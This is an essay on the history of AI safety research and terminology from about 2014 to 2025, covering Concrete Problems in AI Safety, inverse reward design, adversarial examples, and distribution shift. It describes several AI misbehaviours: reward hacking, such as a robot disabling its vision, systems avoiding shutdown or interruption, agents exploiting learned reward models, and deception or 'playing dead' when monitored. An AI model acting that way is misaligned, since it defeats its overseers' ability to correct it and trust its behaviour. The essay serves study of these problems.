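The difference between verification and validity is the most useful part of the scheme. Verification means proving a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For a cleaning robot, φ might include working lights and carpeted floors, and ψ might be that the robot picks up as much dirt as possible. A verified robot can still go wrong if φ is false, for example if its owner moves it to a hospital with tiled floors. It can also go wrong if ψ is a bad requirement. Russell and colleagues took an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot with this requirement empties its dirt container onto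 the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

The article presents the original worry as ordinary research largely by going through the same four areas again for the long term. "Control", which in the short term means handing the wheel of an automated car back to a person, now means dealing with a system that avoids being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task. Long-term "validity" includes "aligning" a powerful system's values with ours, and Russell and colleagues still put "aligning" in quotation marks. MIRI's work on whether a system that rewrites itself can trust its successor comes under verification, next to methods for checking operating systems.

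All four long-term parts of the article refer to "very general and capable" systems. The article mentions superintelligence by name only at the very end of the long-term part on control, and even there it relies mostly on quotations. It repeats the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, together with the panel's wish for more research, and quotes questions about losing control of superintelligences from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study. A reader could use almost the whole article without taking a position on superintelligence.

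Russell and colleagues argued for the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. This is a reasonable argument for a modest budget, but an insurance policy pays out after a fire, and Ng doubted whether research done decades early would help at all. The best reply from Russell and colleagues is their list of research topics, because it contains work that people could start on, such as designing a system that doesn't try to prevent its own shutdown.

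They explained the interest in systems with strong guarantees by quoting a 1994 warning by Etzioni and Daniel Weld that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. In their conclusion, they objected "vigorously" to the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI".

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Eighteen months after Puerto Rico, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley went further in the same direction. They put "safety" in the title of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) but organised the paper around accidents, which they defined as unintended harmful behaviour that may result from the "poor design of real-world AI systems". The definition covers accidents of any size but excludes deliberate misuse, which they listed separately, with privacy, fairness and economic effects, as work they supported.

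The paper's main example is a robot that cleans an office, like the one described earlier. It illustrates five problems:

- Avoiding negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Avoiding reward hacking. The designers reward the robot for an environment free of messes, so it disables its vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
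- Safe exploration. The robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it mustn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift. Methods that worked on a factory floor do damage in an office.

The list groups problems by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Oversight is difficult when the designers know what they want but can't practically check it often. Exploration and distributional shift can cause problems even when the objective is right, because of how the system learns or what it learned.

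The discussion of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates the intended benefit of precision. A designer could subtract from a robot's reward a penalty proportional to *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the office's current state *s*ᵢ and its state *s*₀ when the robot started. But a robot penalized for all change would also try to stop people from moving their chairs. A better penalty would compare the future the robot brings about with the future in which it does nothing. This fails too if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing may mean dropping it.

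*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* next considers penalising the robot's influence, measured by how much information its possible actions carry about what happens afterwards. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit on that measure, because the robot can either press it or not, so a robot could have enormous influence and receive almost no penalty. None of these proposals works as it stands, but a critic can identify exactly where each one fails, which is much harder to do with a general warning about powerful machines.

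Amodei and colleagues also suggested experiments, such as training a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and checking whether its uncertainty estimates stayed calibrated on noisy or accented speech. Some of them had built speech recognisers and had seen the systems transcribe noisy recordings wrongly but with high confidence. Anyone with a speech recogniser could run this experiment in 2016, regardless of their views on superintelligence.

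"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable literature, while side effects and reward hacking had much less, so its suggestions for those two were more exploratory. Those two were the problems of wrong objectives, which had been Russell's worry in 2014. Listing them beside better-developed problems made that worry respectable, but it didn't make them as easy to work on.

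Google announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on 22 June 2016. In the announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that "most previous discussion has been very hypothetical and speculative" and that it was essential to "ground concerns in real machine learning research". This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, since it places the new paper inside science and most earlier discussion outside it or near its edge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is gentler. It says that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could lead to speculation that lacks precision. It describes a "Futurist Community", including MIRI and Bostrom's institute, that had studied some of the same problems at "a more philosophical level", and contrasts this with its own empirical focus.

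The people involved were more closely connected than their different descriptions of safety suggest. Christiano co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and its acknowledgements thank Dewey and Toby Ord, whom the open letter had listed at Bostrom's institute. The paper also did not reject the larger worry. It said that the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge, and that a principled approach should stay relevant as systems became more powerful.

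### From "reliable" to "aligned" to "safe"

Workshops at the big machine learning conferences were the easiest place to start publishing papers like these. "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" ran at ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2016 and at ICML again in 2017. CSER, which co-sponsored the NIPS workshop, names the organisers as Jacob Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Adrian Weller, David Duvenaud and Percy Liang. Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had attended the Puerto Rico meeting, signed the letter and co-written "Concrete Problems".

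In their call for papers for the 2016 NeurIPS workshop *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the organisers asked when a system that has performed well in the past will continue to do so. They wanted to strengthen "reliability engineering for machine learning systems", and listed robustness, awareness of change, adaptation and monitoring. CSER described the workshop's 29 papers as "cutting-edge papers in AI safety". Both descriptions are correct. A researcher could submit a paper on corrupted data to a reliability workshop, and an organisation devoted to existential risk could count it as progress on its own subject.

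The 2016 organisers also asked how to deploy autonomous systems safely "on a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible". This question was the closest in the call to the original worry, but the 2017 version, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, leaves it out. Monitoring is no longer a main topic, and the organisers mention it only when they say that human factors affect how well people can apply or monitor an AI system. The calls don't explain the change, which may only reflect the interests of the people who rewrote the text.

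Another 2017 workshop was titled "Aligned AI", which shifted the emphasis from how consistently a system performs to the goals it pursues. In September 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog with Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini's post, described earlier, dividing safety into specification, robustness and assurance. They planned for later posts to fit broadly within this division, according to Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The following spring, ICLR, another major conference, hosted a workshop whose title combined both emphases, "Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance".

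The call for that workshop, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, put a wide range of problems into the three categories. Specification covered reward hacking and side effects, as well as fairness in hiring and criminal justice. Assurance included protecting the privacy of people in the training data and "interruptibility", the problem that a system may learn to avoid interruptions by its supervisor if they reduce its reward. Russell had given nearly the same reason for expecting a capable machine to protect its own existence. The 2019 call listed interruptibility as one of eleven research topics.

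Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the organisers, wrote that a main goal was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. About 100 people attended the workshop. In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019) counted 35 accepted papers, including five on long-term safety or value alignment and 14 on adversarial examples. Half of the near-term submissions had been on adversarial examples, so the imbalance was already present in the submissions.

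One of the five long-term papers, by Krueger and colleagues, shows the approach at its best. A household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, for example, could make its predictions more accurate by waking the owner early every morning, so that the answer is nearly always yes. The owner wanted good predictions, but the robot would be changing the behaviour it was meant to predict. Krueger and colleagues produced behaviour of this kind in experiments and showed a way to avoid it.

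Panellists at the workshop were more cautious than its title suggested. They thought research on adversarial examples could help with value alignment, because a system that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for the reward function. But they warned that solutions to near-term problems might not carry over to long-term ones, even where the problems looked alike.

### "AI accidents", and what people said about their reasons

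Lee Sharkey made the most openly strategic proposal. He wanted people to talk about "AI accidents" and, in many cases, to stop saying "AI risk". His essay *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* cites articles up to August 2017 and takes its definition of an accident from "Concrete Problems". He pointed out that "AI risk" can mean any danger from AI, including misuse and unemployment, but people worried about superintelligence often used it to mean a catastrophic accident. A sceptic who rejected "AI risk" in this narrower sense therefore seemed to reject all safety work.

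Sharkey thought that the word "accidents" would put failures of very different severity on one scale. At the low end, a self-driving car crashes, or a robot told to cook dinner cooks the cat. Racially biased software in the courts and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 are also on the scale, and at the top is a superintelligence with a badly designed objective. Sceptics and worried people would then disagree only about how far up the scale to look. The word also makes it clear to newcomers that nobody is predicting malicious machines, so the subject is harder to dismiss as science fiction.

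He expected a further benefit in governments, where an official might be embarrassed to bring up superintelligence. If the agenda said "AI accidents", it would include the largest accidents unless someone removed them. But officials could agree to the phrase without agreeing on what it covers. One who supports preventing AI accidents may be thinking only of car crashes, and may feel misled on learning what else is included. The word "accidents" also leaves out some dangers. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence without any misuse or system failure, because of how competing countries respond to it.

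Sharkey's frankness makes his essay good evidence about his own motives, but not about anyone else's. The open letter, the priorities article and "Concrete Problems" never say they were worded to win over sceptics. "Concrete Problems" gives a different reason for its wording, which is that extreme scenarios make discussion imprecise. Other participants did say they wanted to change the field. CSER wrote that the workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". The organisers of the 2019 workshop wanted conference-goers to be more aware that good effects on society aren't automatic. In an interview that Sharkey quotes, Russell said that people still had to specify that they meant beneficial AI, but that eventually this would just be called AI.

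Later observers interpreted the terminology as a way of gaining acceptance. Krueger's view is that people adopted a broad meaning of "AI safety" to make their subject legitimate. He and Critch also suggested that researchers explained their work through smaller problems because it applied to those too. Both interpretations are plausible, and both come from people who knew the community well. But "Concrete Problems" was written by people who worked on machine learning systems, and they may simply have thought that these were the right problems to study. The paper also cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in its introduction, which would be odd if they were trying to hide the connection to his work.

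A label has the same effects whatever people's motives for using it. *What Is AI Safety?*, a 2025 paper on what that term should cover, notes that the boundaries of a discipline influence what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge research. A student who enters a field called "reliable machine learning" will read different papers from one who enters "AI alignment", even if both start with the same experiment.

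### "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" and the categories still in use

Five years after "Concrete Problems", *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems". Steinhardt and John Schulman worked on both papers. The new list has four headings. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events, and monitoring means detecting hazards, including abilities that a model's makers don't know about. Alignment means building models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers around the systems, such as cyberattacks and poor government decisions.

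The revision responded to changes in the technology. The robots and speech recognisers of the 2016 paper had fairly obvious limits, but GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had learned some arithmetic that nobody had set out to teach it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to search large models for hidden abilities before releasing them. They also thought that a capable system might learn to deceive people, without malice, because deception helped it win their approval. Their examples included simple digital organisms that had evolved to "play dead" when they were being monitored.

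"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) is in some ways closer to the original worry than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). It defines the field as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Alignment, which Russell and colleagues had placed under validity and in quotation marks, has its own heading. The end of that section discusses systems that seek power or try to preserve themselves, as another unintended consequence for researchers to detect and reduce.

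Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that safety work should start early. They cited an estimate from a 1984 report on aircraft that about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. Aircraft engineering differs from machine learning, so the estimate is only suggestive. But if machine learning is similar, following Ng's argument and waiting for the final design would mean missing most of the chances to make the system safe.

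They ended by observing that communities don't ask for "safe bridges", just for bridges. By then Yudkowsky had used the comparison against the word "safety", and Russell had used it to argue that the goal of AI research should change. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had used it to argue that making AI robust and reliable is a central part of designing it. They all wanted engineers to treat the problem as part of their job, but they didn't all mean the same problem, since everyone already agrees that a bridge should stay up, while the requirement itself is in doubt in discussions of alignment.

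Many of the categories in the 2015 and 2016 papers have lasted, though the papers themselves are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers still use "robustness", "monitoring" and "alignment" as ordinary names for areas of work. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses all four headings from Hendrycks and colleagues, but moves alignment into a separate problem about harmful goals. DeepMind's three categories spread to policy work. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from a Georgetown University think tank, sorts accidents into failures of robustness, specification and assurance. The Partnership on AI's *Safety Critical AI* programme likewise aims to help avert "accidents, misuses, and unintended consequences".

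Verification has returned in a more ambitious form. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to connect the two. These correspond closely to the φ, the ψ and the proof in the article by Russell and colleagues, and writing a correct ψ is still difficult. "Validity" has mostly disappeared as a heading, and researchers now discuss its subject matter as specification or alignment. Of the five problems from 2016, reward hacking and scalable oversight are everyday terms in work on language models. Safe exploration, which made most sense for robots learning by trial and error, comes up less often.

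## How worries about powerful systems became problems of uncertainty, robustness and reliability

A heading such as "robustness" doesn't specify what to measure, but from about 2014 researchers developed testable versions of three parts of the original worry. The fear that a machine will pursue the wrong goal became a problem about uncertainty, the fear that it will exploit any flaw in its instructions became a problem about adversarial examples, and the fear that it will behave well only until conditions change became a problem about reliability. Some of these researchers had superintelligence in mind, while others were thinking about spam filters or medical diagnosis. Much of what they studied predated the reframing.

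### Uncertainty about the reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a Berkeley paper that Russell co-authored, took up his worry about machines that pursue an imperfect objective. Its introduction mentions King Midas. The paper proposed that a robot should treat its reward function (the rule that scores what it does) only as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as the definition, and should interpret it in light of the conditions the designer had in mind.

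In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects dirt paths and grass, and it doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reaching the target earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while the route around the lava takes 6. If Alice's reward function scores lava as 0, the short route earns 10 − 4 = 6 and the longer one earns 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot drives into the lava.

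Now suppose the robot treats the value of lava as an unknown number, *v*. Alice wrote her reward function for places without lava, where *v* doesn't affect any route's score. The robot would have behaved just as well there whatever *v* was, so the 0 in her reward function is no evidence of lava's value. If the robot initially gave +1, 0 and −10 equal probability, it still does. Their average is −3, so the robot expects 6 − 3 = 3 from crossing and takes the dry route, which is worth 4.

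The general method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the training environment. If *W* is the reward function Alice wrote and *R* is the one she meant, then P(*W* | *R*) is proportional to exp(β*V*). Here *V* is the average score, measured by *R*, of a robot that follows *W* in the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible *R* given *W*, which is proportional to P(*W* | *R*) × P(*R*), where P(*R*) is the probability the robot assigned to *R* beforehand.

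The robot in the example goes round because its average guess about lava is bad, not because it is unsure. If the three possible values for lava were +10, 0 and −10, the average would be 0 and the robot would cross, just as it did when it took Alice's reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw that a planner that maximises expected reward ignores its uncertainty in this way. Their robot instead samples possible reward functions and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. If −10 is in the sample, crossing is worth 6 − 10 = −4 in the worst case, so the robot goes round.

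"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, but lava covered 5 per cent of each test map. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements for each square. In another version, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some squares, and the robot headed for a target that both recognised. All the robots did much worse when they first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because they were fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target.

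Machine learning researchers had good reasons to take this seriously. Bayesian inference was standard, and cautious planning has a long history in finance. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Russell and Andrew Ng wrote one of the early papers on it in 2000. Ng thus helped create a technique that people worried about superintelligence later adopted, though he thought their worry was premature. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) found that most of the conference papers relevant to long-term safety were related to inverse reinforcement learning, and wished for more variety.

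The Lavaland version leaves out much of the worry. The victim is the robot, whereas Midas lost his food and family. Alice also knows the right answer, if only implicitly; *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, describes the true reward as one "which the designer knows implicitly". That answer must be among the possibilities the robot considers. If the robot considered only +1 and 0, even careful inference would not keep it out of the lava. And a robot that plans for the worst will avoid anything new, including a pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out.

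Lavaland also leaves out Russell's prediction that a capable system would protect its own operation. The robot can't resist Alice, and the method assumes that it already aims to do what she intends. Several of the same researchers studied robots with off switches elsewhere, so the omission was a choice about this one paper. Pieter Abbeel, another of the group, ended a keynote at the same 2017 conference by asking how to make sure that machines share our values, given that "at some point, they might be smarter than us". The Future of Life Institute's report on the conference, *Deep Safety* (2017), quotes him with approval.

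### Adversarial examples and the search for reward

The case of adversarial examples is unusual because the people involved explained the reframing in public. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) says that AI safety usually brings to mind very hard problems, such as controlling agents "significantly more intelligent than human beings". It then argues that adversarial examples "give us some traction on AI safety", because they show that simple algorithms already behave in ways their designers didn't intend. Six people wrote the post, including Abbeel and Ian Goodfellow, who had done much to explain adversarial examples.

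Computer security researchers already cared about this problem. Goodfellow's 2017 slides, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, trace it back to work on fooling spam filters in 2004. Spammers have an obvious reason to try to get past filters, so people could take the problem seriously without a theory of superintelligence. The 2013 discovery about image recognition added a scientific puzzle, because the changes that fooled the networks were too small for people to see.

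*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. A simple model multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε raises the inputs with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε, so that every change pushes the total the same way. If the average absolute weight is *m*, the total moves by ε × *m* × *n*. With changes of 0.05, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and 1,000 inputs, it moves by 5.

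Suppose a cleaning robot treats a total above 0 as rubbish and a total below 0 as somebody's belongings. If a vase's score shifts from −3 to +2, the robot throws it away. Random changes of the same size would have little effect, because most of them would cancel out. If all the weights had the same absolute value, random changes of 0.05 up or down would typically move the total by only about 0.16. This is why a network can classify noisy pictures well and still be easy to fool on purpose. The problem gets worse with larger images, because doubling the number of inputs doubles the shift without making any single change more visible.

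To attack a neural network, an attacker first calculates whether raising each input slightly would increase or reduce the network's error, then changes every input by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits readable to people. One network got 89.4 per cent of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. When they trained a network on altered digits as well as normal ones, its error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9 per cent, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4 per cent.

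The explanation assumes that a network behaves almost like the simple model near a given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found it false. The networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic is still correct for the simple model, and the attack works on real networks, but the arithmetic doesn't fully explain why it works on them.

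So far, the problem has been outsiders who want to fool a system. At the "Aligned AI" workshop in December 2017, Goodfellow connected it to the original worry about powerful systems. He claimed in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* (2017) that anyone who wants to guarantee safety through alignment probably has to solve adversarial robustness first. He started from a common plan for alignment, in which engineers train a model to predict how people would judge an outcome, because nobody can write down everything people want. The model's predictions then serve as the reward for an agent. This reward model is itself learned, so it will give very high scores to some outcomes that people would hate. An agent that maximises its reward searches for the highest scores just as an attacker would, even when no outsider is trying to fool the system.

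According to this argument, the agent attacks its own reward model in the ordinary course of its work, without any enemy or malice. The argument is a technical version of Russell's genie. The Future of Life Institute report linked it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

The danger could grow with the agent's abilities. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives top marks to one outcome in 100. An agent that picked an outcome at random would have a 1 per cent chance of hitting one of these errors. If the errors are independent, an agent that compares 200 outcomes has about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. Comparing more outcomes raises that chance further, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

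Goodfellow also thought that uncertainty would not make the plan work. He noted that many proposals, including work by Hadfield-Menell, rely on the agent having low confidence in the right situations. But adversarial examples often produce higher confidence than ordinary inputs. Suppose that something about the lava leads Alice's robot to assign probabilities of 0.98 to +1, 0.01 to 0 and 0.01 to −10. Lava is then worth 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88 on average, so the robot calculates an expected value of 6.88 for crossing and 4 for going round. It crosses, even though it represents its uncertainty and calculates correctly.

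A robot that plans for the worst case is harder to mislead, but it considers only the reward functions in its sample. If −10 has a probability of 0.01 and the robot draws 50 samples, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of them is −10, in which case this robot crosses too. It could draw more samples, but an adversarial example might make the probability of −10 much smaller than 0.01.

The argument doesn't establish whether an agent would reach the inputs that fool its reward model. An attacker can set every pixel separately, but a robot in an office can only move things around, and it may be unable to produce the worst inputs that way. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) also narrows the claim. It argues that an aligned system that attackers can fool is not necessarily dangerous in itself, and that the greater concern is a flaw in the helper models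 engineers use to align the main system. Goodfellow's reward model is one of these helper models.

Most research on adversarial examples, however, was about small changes to pictures. The limit on the size of these changes, ε, is convenient because a panda with invisible noise added is still a panda, so researchers already know the right answer. An agent seeking reward has no such limit and could make large changes to its surroundings. Goodfellow told the workshop that examples within the limit were "not the real problem", and that for alignment, researchers should study the inputs that reward-maximising agents will visit. This is much harder because nobody has a list of those inputs or of the right answers for them. The researcher Adam Gleave made a related complaint on the podcast AXRP (2020), saying that an image classifier only outputs a label, whereas people care about the behaviour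 of entire systems that act in the world.

People worried about superintelligence feared that a machine would outwit humans, whereas in the usual security problem, such as a paper about stickers on stop signs, a human attacker outwits a fairly unintelligent machine. Goodfellow's argument connects the two problems, but a researcher can spend years defending image classifiers without needing it.

### Reliability when conditions change

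A machine may pass every test and still do something terrible in a situation that nobody tested. Bostrom worried most about changes in the machine's own power, since a system might behave well only while it was too weak to get away with behaving badly. Machine learning researchers already had a general version of this problem. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that most of their work assumed that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. Researchers knew that this assumption often fails in practice, so anyone who studied what happens when it fails was filling a recognised gap and didn't need to mention superintelligence.

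The simplest way to measure the effect of distribution shift is to compare a system's score in settings like those it trained on with its score in new ones. If a robot labels 95 per cent of objects correctly in offices like the ones it trained in and 80 per cent correctly in hospitals, its score drops by 15 points. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with the shift, because objects in hospitals may be harder to label. A fair comparison therefore also needs the hospital score of a robot that trained in hospitals.

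*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of comparison easy to repeat by collecting ten datasets with data from different "domains", such as hospitals, wildlife cameras or regions of the world. In some datasets, the test domains are new. A model might learn to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals and then be tested on slides from another. In other datasets, the domains are the same but their proportions change, and researchers score the model on the domain where it does worst, because an average over all domains would hide poor results in one. One model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3 per cent of the time in the Americas and 32.8 per cent in Africa.

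Models trained in the standard way performed substantially worse under distribution shift on all ten datasets, and existing methods for dealing with such shifts didn't close the gap. Koh and colleagues also warned that robustness to one kind of shift may not carry over to another. For example, a method that improved performance on ordinary photographs could consistently reduce it on satellite images.

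Agents need a slightly different test, because some failures matter more than others. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small test environments from DeepMind. In one of them, an agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the test then moves the bridge up or down by one square. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) used similar grids and counted how often the agent reached the goal separately from how often it ended up in the lava. Wandering about until time ran out was an acceptable failure, but a single success rate would have counted it the same as ending up in the lava.

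A robot that can't cope with a hospital might at least detect that it is no longer in an office. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a very simple way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier normally gives each possible label a probability, and they used the highest one to measure how familiar the input was. They cited "Concrete Problems" and wrote that estimating when a model is in error was "of great concern to AI Safety".

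They scored the detector by AUROC, which measures how often a randomly chosen familiar example gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 50 per cent, and a perfect detector scores 100 per cent. The detector scored 90 per cent with a network that had learned to read handwritten digits. The network's average confidence on random noise was 91 per cent, but its confidence on real digits was usually even higher. The detector did far worse with a program that had learned to label parts of speech in newspaper articles. It scored only 61 per cent when the unfamiliar examples were blog posts, which were fairly close to the program's training material.

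*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) added a measure of how many unfamiliar images get through when the threshold is set to let through 95 per cent of familiar ones. This is closer to how a company might set an alarm. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the name "out-of-distribution detection" and finds that their baseline was still not easy to beat five years later.

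Calibration has the longest history of these measures. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses a score from 1950 and a type of chart from 1983 that statisticians call a reliability diagram. The chart plots how often a model is right against how confident it is, so a calibrated model produces a diagonal line.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, summarise miscalibration in a single number, the "expected calibration error". They group predictions by confidence, take the difference in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a robot labels 1,000 objects. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 95 per cent but it is right 85 per cent of the time. For the other 400, its average confidence is 70 per cent and it is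 right 65 per cent of the time. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. For high-risk uses, the paper also describes a stricter measure, the largest difference in any group, which here is 10 points.

Guo and colleagues found that a small 1990s-style network was well calibrated, while a much deeper and more accurate modern one was badly overconfident. A one-parameter adjustment fixed most of the problem on most datasets. Their result describes the networks of 2017. *VOLTA* (2026) notes in a review of this work that some later designs were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

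A robot can be perfectly calibrated without helping its owner decide which objects to check. If it classifies 80 per cent of objects correctly, it could achieve this by reporting 80 per cent confidence every time. Calibration also counts a crushed vase and a misplaced sweet wrapper as one error each. And Guo and colleagues assumed that the data used for the adjustment came from the same distribution as the data the network would later process, which is not true when a robot moves to a hospital.

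Researchers studying distribution shift also limited their problem. Koh and colleagues chose only shifts that seemed solvable, since no model can perform well under every conceivable change. That is sensible for a benchmark, but Bostrom worried about the change from a weak system to a very powerful one, and nobody can collect test data on that change before it happens.

Most of these measures also compare a system's answers with the correct answers, so a robot with the wrong objective could still get a perfect score. Work on learning agents can include changes in the objective, and *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. In one of its tests, the penalty for hitting an obstacle falls from 10 to 1 and the penalty for each move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1. But the experimenters change the points they award, which is different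 from discovering that an agent has been pursuing another objective all along.

### Formal problems, benchmarks and sponsors

In return, researchers gained exact objects to study, such as a probability distribution over reward functions, a limit ε on changes to an input, or the difference between two distributions. They could prove things about these objects and catch each other's mistakes. For example, the linear account of adversarial examples was precise enough for someone to show that its main assumption was false, which no one had managed to do with the comparison to a genie.

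These problems also got benchmarks, though some got much better ones than others. Anyone could download the handwritten digits, set ε to 0.25 and report an error rate that others could compare with their own. *WILDS* came with software and a public leaderboard. Inverse reward design had Lavaland, a small grid built for one paper, and progress there was harder to compare. This may be one reason Krakovna counted so many more papers on adversarial examples than on long-term safety at the 2019 workshop.

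The new problems also appealed to a wider range of sponsors. Makers of self-driving cars had an obvious interest in them, and researchers often used cars as an example. Guo and colleagues imagined a car that relies more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector is unsure, and OpenAI warned that attackers could use paint or stickers to make a car misread a stop sign. Google, which was developing self-driving cars at the time, employed Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy.

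It is harder to show that car makers paid for this research. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges support from the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy (a foundation concerned with risks from advanced AI), the US Air Force's research office and the National Science Foundation. One paper could thus attract money from people with very different worries. Guo and colleagues had support from the National Science Foundation, the Gates Foundation and the US Navy's research office. Gimpel worked at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, but he and Hendrycks used medical diagnosis as their example of a serious accident. Koh and colleagues tried a dataset of driving scenes from different places, but left it out of their benchmark because the models didn't do noticeably worse when the place changed.

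## The view that milder words lose the problem

Some people who fear losing control of powerful AI think the field gave up too much to win over ordinary researchers and sponsors. They remember "AI safety" as the name for the worry that a capable system would pursue the wrong goal and nobody could stop or correct it. Once the term also covered car crashes, a researcher could truthfully say she worked on AI safety without ever thinking about loss of control. The smaller problems are easier to test and publish, so most newcomers choose them. Outsiders who see the field growing then assume that somebody is working on loss of control.

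Nate Soares of MIRI made a version of this complaint in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* (October 2022). He argues that researchers should drop the label "AI safety" if it leads them to mistake a hard problem for a far easier one. For Soares, the hard problem is building an artificial general intelligence that can safely end the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which a careless developer could destroy the world. The easy one is building something harmless but useless. Engineers can already build systems that won't destroy the world, such as cleaning robots.

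### From "safety" to "notkilleveryoneism"

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, criticises the people who hold this view and thinks their political strategy can't work. In Landau-Taylor's account, they first called themselves "AI safety" advocates, and groups with smaller concerns took over the name to borrow their intellectual authority. The original advocates switched to "AI alignment" rather than fight over the old name in public, but outsiders took that one too. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", hoping nobody could take it, but few of the people it was meant for adopted it.

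This history is oversimplified. MIRI can't have chosen "alignment" to escape the deliberate broadening of "AI safety", because its drafts already had "aligned AI" in November 2014 and Krueger dates the broadening to around 2015. People may still have switched to "alignment" later for that reason. Landau-Taylor blames outsiders for the broadening, whereas Krueger thinks the people worried about existential risk did it themselves, to gain legitimacy. If Krueger is right, outsiders who used "AI safety" broadly were doing what those people had encouraged.

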